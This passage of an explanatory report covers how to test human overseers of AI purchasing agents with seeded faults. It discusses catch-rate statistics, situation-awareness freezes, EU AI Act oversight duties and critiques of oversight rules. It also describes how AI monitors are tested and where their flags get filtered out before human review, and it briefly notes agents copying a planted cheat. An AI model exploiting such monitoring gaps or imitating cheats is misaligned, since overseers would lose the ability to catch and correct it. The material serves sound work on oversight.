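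The library should include faults that no single message reveals. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes sub-agents that each optimise their own part of a problem and produce individually valid outputs. For the manufacturer, such a fault could be a certificate that expires two days before a delivery.

What a test covers depends on where the tester inserts the fault. A forged invoice sent by email tests the agents, the automatic checks and the overseers together, while one placed directly in the approval queue tests only the overseers.

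### Freezing the work to ask questions

The best-known measure of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed in the 1980s for fighter pilots. The tester stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens, asks what was happening, and compares the answers with the simulator's records. At the manufacturer, the questions might be:

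| Level of awareness | Example question |
|---|---|
| Perceiving | Which supplier is due to receive the largest payment in the queue? |
| Understanding | Which open purchase conflicts with one of its own documents? |
| Anticipating | Which payment will be the first that nobody can call back? |

Endsley advises waiting three to five minutes before the first freeze and at least one minute between freezes. Freezes of up to two minutes have caused no undue difficulty. Each freeze should use questions picked at random from a fixed set, because people who know what the tester will ask shift their attention to it. Comparing two displays has taken 30 to 60 answers to each question for each display. Anaesthetists in one trial quickly learned to check the monitors when the questioner walked in, so software should trigger the freeze.

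Researchers in Norway adapted the method for nuclear control rooms by asking whether a value had risen, fallen or stayed the same. This lets them count false alarms as well as misses. An overseer who says everything has changed will miss no real changes but will raise many false alarms.

The freezes might disturb the work. Endsley had six former fighter pilots fly 90 simulated missions, and neither a freeze nor the expectation of one significantly changed how many aircraft they shot down or lost. Six pilots are too few to rule out a small effect. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a summary of 14 earlier reviews, found that they disagree about whether freezes interfere, and that evidence on the method's reliability is inconsistent.

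### What awareness scores predict

People with higher awareness scores tend to perform better, but the link is weaker than it once seemed. A review by Endsley put the average correlation between SAGAT scores and performance at 0.46. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, showed that this review had averaged only results that were statistically significant or nearly so. When they included all 241 results reported in 38 of its papers, for SAGAT and other measures, the average fell to 0.29, and 92% of the results were below the 0.46 that they calculated as the review's overall average.

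Bakdash (2021) then systematically reviewed the literature and found an average correlation of 0.26 between situation awareness scores and performance, across 678 results from 77 papers. At that correlation, awareness scores account for about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. A newer analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), calls the association moderate.

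The link is weak partly because people don't always act on what they know. In a 1993 flight-simulator study by Midkiff and Hansman, airline pilots about to land overheard radio calls suggesting that another aircraft was still on the runway. Many asked the controller or each other about it instead of breaking off the landing at once. These pilots could have scored full marks on a quiz. Similarly, an overseer may suspect an invoice but let it through because a senior buyer placed the order.

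SAGAT is more useful for finding out what a display fails to convey. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, it detected an expected difference, for example between two systems, in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. These percentages don't show how large the differences were. If most overseers at the manufacturer can name the largest payment but not the purchase with conflicting dates, the company knows which part of the screen to change, but not how many forged invoices the overseers would stop.

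Asking people to rate their own awareness is cheaper but gives a company less information. Most studies in the same review found no significant correlation between self-ratings and SAGAT scores, and self-ratings may mainly reflect confidence and workload. Testers who collect both can still compare them to see where people are overconfident. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of pilots supervising groups of drones, combined freezes with self-ratings, performance records and interviews.

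### How many seeded faults are enough

Suppose the manufacturer's overseers catch 24 of 30 seeded faults, or 80%. Chance affects this result, because another 30 faults from the same library might have produced 21 catches or 27. A standard formula by the statistician Edwin Wilson gives a 95% interval for the true catch rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of faults caught, n is the number of faults, and z is 1.96. If the overseers catch 24 out of 30 faults, the interval runs from about 63% to 90%, so they might be missing anywhere from one fault in ten to more than one in three.

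| Faults caught | 95% interval | Shifts needed at eight faults a shift |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 63% to 90% | 4 |
| 48 of 60 | 68% to 88% | 8 |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | 13 |
| 200 of 250 | 75% to 84% | 32 |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many faults. Confirming a high catch rate takes many faults even if overseers miss none. To be 95% confident that overseers catch at least 95% of forged invoices, the company would have to see them catch 59 in a row.

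Small samples are especially unreliable for judging individuals. If one overseer catches 24 of 30 and a colleague catches 20 of 30, two equally good people would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time by chance. Airports have the same problem when they test screeners by inserting images of weapons into luggage scans. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining data until the sample is large enough and using a large library of items that represent what screeners need to find.

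The formula also assumes that the seeded faults are a fair sample of the real ones. Testing overseers with thirty versions of the same forged invoice measures how well they recognise that forgery, but not how well they recognise duplicate orders or expired certificates. Even a varied set of seeded faults includes only those that somebody thought of. The company should report results separately for each kind of fault, although this makes each sample smaller.

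Seeding eight faults a shift is a compromise, because fewer would be more realistic but would make the test take longer. The overseers receive 72 approval requests an hour, and about 1.6% of these are harmful if the risk score works well. Adding one seeded fault an hour raises that to about 3%. People find a larger share of targets when targets are more common, so the measured catch rate may be somewhat too high.

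### Comparing early with late, and people with software

Detecting a decline takes many more faults than measuring a single rate. If the true catch rate falls from 80% in the first two hours of a shift to 60% in the last two, the tester needs about 80 faults in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline. At four faults per period, that takes 20 shifts. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the tester needs about 290 faults in each period, or 73 shifts.

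Airports can detect much smaller changes because they have many screeners. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study of inserted threats at checkpoints. When workload was high, the detection rate had dropped by 2% after ten minutes, and it then fell faster. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. The manufacturer could never detect a fall from 80% to 78% with two overseers, because it would need about 6,500 faults in each period. It should still limit the length of watches, because a test that finds no decline may have been too small to detect one.

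The tester should also measure how much human oversight adds to the software's automatic checks. Langer and colleagues report that a working group at their seminar proposed measuring performance with and without oversight, among other measures. Suppose the automatic checks alone block 70 of 100 seeded faults. Overseers then handle the approval queue and review what the software blocked. If they catch 12 faults that the software missed but release five that it blocked, the full system stops 77.

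The two systems differ only on these 17 faults. If the overseers made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would still occur about 14% of the time, so even 100 faults aren't enough here to tell whether they help. The tester should also count sound actions, because overseers who stop no additional faults may still be worth having if they release dozens of genuine orders that the software blocked.

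AI companies seem to publish too little for outsiders to make this comparison. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, looks at how Anthropic and OpenAI check their own agents' work after the event. Both companies test an AI monitor with artificial attacks. Anthropic reports how often the monitor flags these attacks, but a later filter can discard a flagged case before any person sees it. GovAI wants companies to report what share of their agents' output they monitor, how many of the artificial attacks reach human reviewers, how many the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes.

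### Records that can reveal a decline

Between tests, ordinary records can give an earlier warning:

| Record | Possible sign of trouble | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per review | Reviews get shorter | Overseers may have become more skilled, or a better screen may save them time. A long review may mean that someone left the desk. |
| Age of the queue | Requests wait longer | The queue also shortens when people approve without reading. An average can hide one urgent request that nobody has opened. |
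| Override rate, the share of actions that overseers refuse or change | Overseers refuse fewer actions | Agents may have improved. A high rate may mean that overseers hold sound orders. |
| Faults that others report later | Suppliers, auditors or the bank find more | Some faults take months to surface, and others never do. |

The company should track review times separately for each kind of action. Otherwise, if agents start sending more small reorders for approval, the average review will get shorter even though overseers spend as long as before on each new bank account.

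Seeded faults make the other records easier to interpret. If reviews shorten from 45 to 30 seconds and the catch rate holds steady, the overseers have probably become more efficient. If it also falls, they are probably checking less. With eight faults a shift, it could take weeks to tell which is happening, so if review time on risky payments drops sharply, someone should sit with the overseers and watch how they work.

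### The ethics of hidden tests

Secretly planting faults to test overseers deceives them, and the company may be tempted to use the results against them. The company can avoid most of the deception by telling overseers, before they take the job, that it plants faults, why, and who will see the results. Only the timing and content of the faults need to stay secret.

The results should mainly serve to improve the system. *Covert Testing*, an archived page from the US Transportation Security Administration, says its hidden tests are meant to find weaknesses in training, procedures or technology, although many people assume they are meant to catch out an officer. *Simulating for real* recommends covert drills at airport checkpoints in a psychologically safe setting, where officers can reflect on what happened. If the manufacturer punished people for misses, they could protect themselves by holding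 every slightly unusual order, which would improve their catch rate but leave the factories waiting for parts.

Overseers may also learn to recognise the tests. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger raise the concern that some inserted weapons look artificial, which could undermine the method. At the manufacturer, a seeded invoice might stand out because its supplier has no order history. Mistaking a real forgery for a test is more dangerous, because the overseer may not warn anyone. Overseers should therefore treat every fault as real until the tester says otherwise.

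American airport testers make their tests harder once officers consistently pass them. That keeps the training useful, but it means this year's catch rate can't be compared with last year's. The manufacturer could keep one set of faults of steady difficulty for measurement and another for practice.

Seeded faults can also affect people and agents outside the test. An overseer might call a real supplier and accuse it of fraud, so the tester has to be reachable and ready to step in. Agents may copy what they see, as they did in Vaid's experiments after a single planted cheat. The tester should remove each fault from the agents' shared records as soon as the overseers have responded. If agents could imitate a trick, the tester should plant it only in a simulator.

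### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

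These duties now begin later than planned. Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that amendments in force since 27 July postponed this to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the date is 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include both articles.

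Purchasing isn't on the Annex III list, so the manufacturer's agents would probably not count as high-risk. If the company used similar agents to screen job applicants, they probably would.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says that key standards weren't ready and that companies didn't know how to demonstrate compliance. The planned standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still a draft when the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply, but only after the Commission has published a reference to the final version in the EU's Official Journal. Companies should check for that reference before relying on the standard.

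### Whether a passed test would be enough

Passing a test would be good evidence of compliance with Article 14, but not proof, because the article sets no minimum catch rate. One of Langer and colleagues' working groups, made up of lawyers and other researchers, concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgment about how much risk is acceptable. The group also asked whether the Act allows highly autonomous AI in high-risk areas at all, a question that can't be settled by measuring catch rates.

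The test also covers only some of what the law protects. Overseers might catch 95% of seeded errors in job applications while the system slowly disadvantages older applicants, a pattern that can't be seen in any single application. A test result from March is weak evidence of how well the oversight works after the system gets a new model in June.

Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, asks organisations to limit in advance what agents can do and which tools and data they can reach, and to define when a person must approve an action. It also warns about automation bias. A seeded-fault test fits this framework well because it shows whether those approvals achieve anything. But a company could pass the test and still fall short of the framework by giving its agents access to systems they don't need.

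The Australian framework by Reid and colleagues puts more weight on who can act. They want an organisation to work out which risks its own controls can address, and to decide whether to deploy at all before it chooses those controls. If a fault begins with a supplier's agent and only the supplier can stop it, testing the manufacturer's overseers would not show whether it would be stopped.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

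In 2022 the researcher Ben Green argued that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies on the oversight of government algorithms, such as software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies then create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. They also let agencies and vendors blame the official who accepted a bad recommendation instead of answering for the decision to use the software.

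Much of the evidence on AI agents supports Green's first point. In Anthropic's approval study, testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, but a company with the same arrangement could truthfully say that a person approves every command. The concern about blame is also plausible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

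Some replies accept much of the evidence but draw a different conclusion. Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight can be effective under certain conditions, so poor results may show that an organisation hasn't met them. This is reasonable, but the organisation then has to show that it has met them. The legal scholar Johann Laux proposes building distrust into the institutions around overseers, for example by giving overseers fixed terms and having several people decide together. This could help against carelessness or bias, though pairs in Skitka's flight simulator missed as many events as individuals did.

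Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that a person in the loop may serve purposes other than correcting errors. A person can give a hearing to someone who has lost a benefit, or slow a process that would otherwise move too fast. A catch rate doesn't measure either of these. But this objection matters little for the manufacturer, whose overseers are there to stop harmful payments.

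Green wanted government agencies to justify using an algorithm in the first place, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and put both to public review before adopting it. He didn't propose simply removing people. The test described here could supply the evidence about oversight, but it could also become another way to legitimise a flawed system if the company picks easy faults or publishes only its good results. An outsider should therefore run the test, with a pass mark that nobody can change afterwards.

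### When to slow, narrow or drop the system

Suppose criminals send the manufacturer two forged invoices a month, each asking for a first payment of €40,000 to a new account. Letting agents handle first payments saves €10,000 a month in staff time. If buyers working by hand would catch nearly all the forgeries, using agents for first payments is worthwhile only if the overseers catch at least 87.5% of them. Missing the other 12.5% would lose an average of €10,000 of the €80,000 at risk each month, which would cancel out the saving.

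Catching 24 of 30 faults doesn't settle whether the company would come out ahead, because the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%. At 90%, missed faults would cost the company €8,000 a month, leaving it slightly ahead. They would cost €16,000 at 80% and almost €30,000 at 63%. If the overseers later caught 76 of 80 new faults, the interval would run from 88% to 98%, which is just enough. Until then, buyers should make the first payments themselves.

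Slowing the agents is the right response if overseers miss faults because they lack time. The tester can check this by showing overseers the same kinds of fault and allowing three minutes for each instead of 45 seconds. If overseers still miss the faults, slowing the agents will delay the mistakes without preventing them.

Restricting what the agents can do works better when the trouble comes from one kind of action. The agents could still collect the documents for a first payment and leave the payment to a buyer. Passi and Singh call this kind of control "steering": setting an agent's task, limits and permissions before it starts. They warn that steering has limits, and people can't restrict an agent in ways they haven't thought of.

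The company shouldn't deploy the agents if a missed fault could do serious, irreversible harm, neither people nor software can reliably stop it, and removing the dangerous actions would leave nothing worth automating. All three conditions are unlikely to hold for purchasing, where most of the work is harmless, but are more likely to hold for agents that control a chemical process or decide which patients get urgent treatment. If the test result for such agents is unclear, they should stay off while the tester collects more data.
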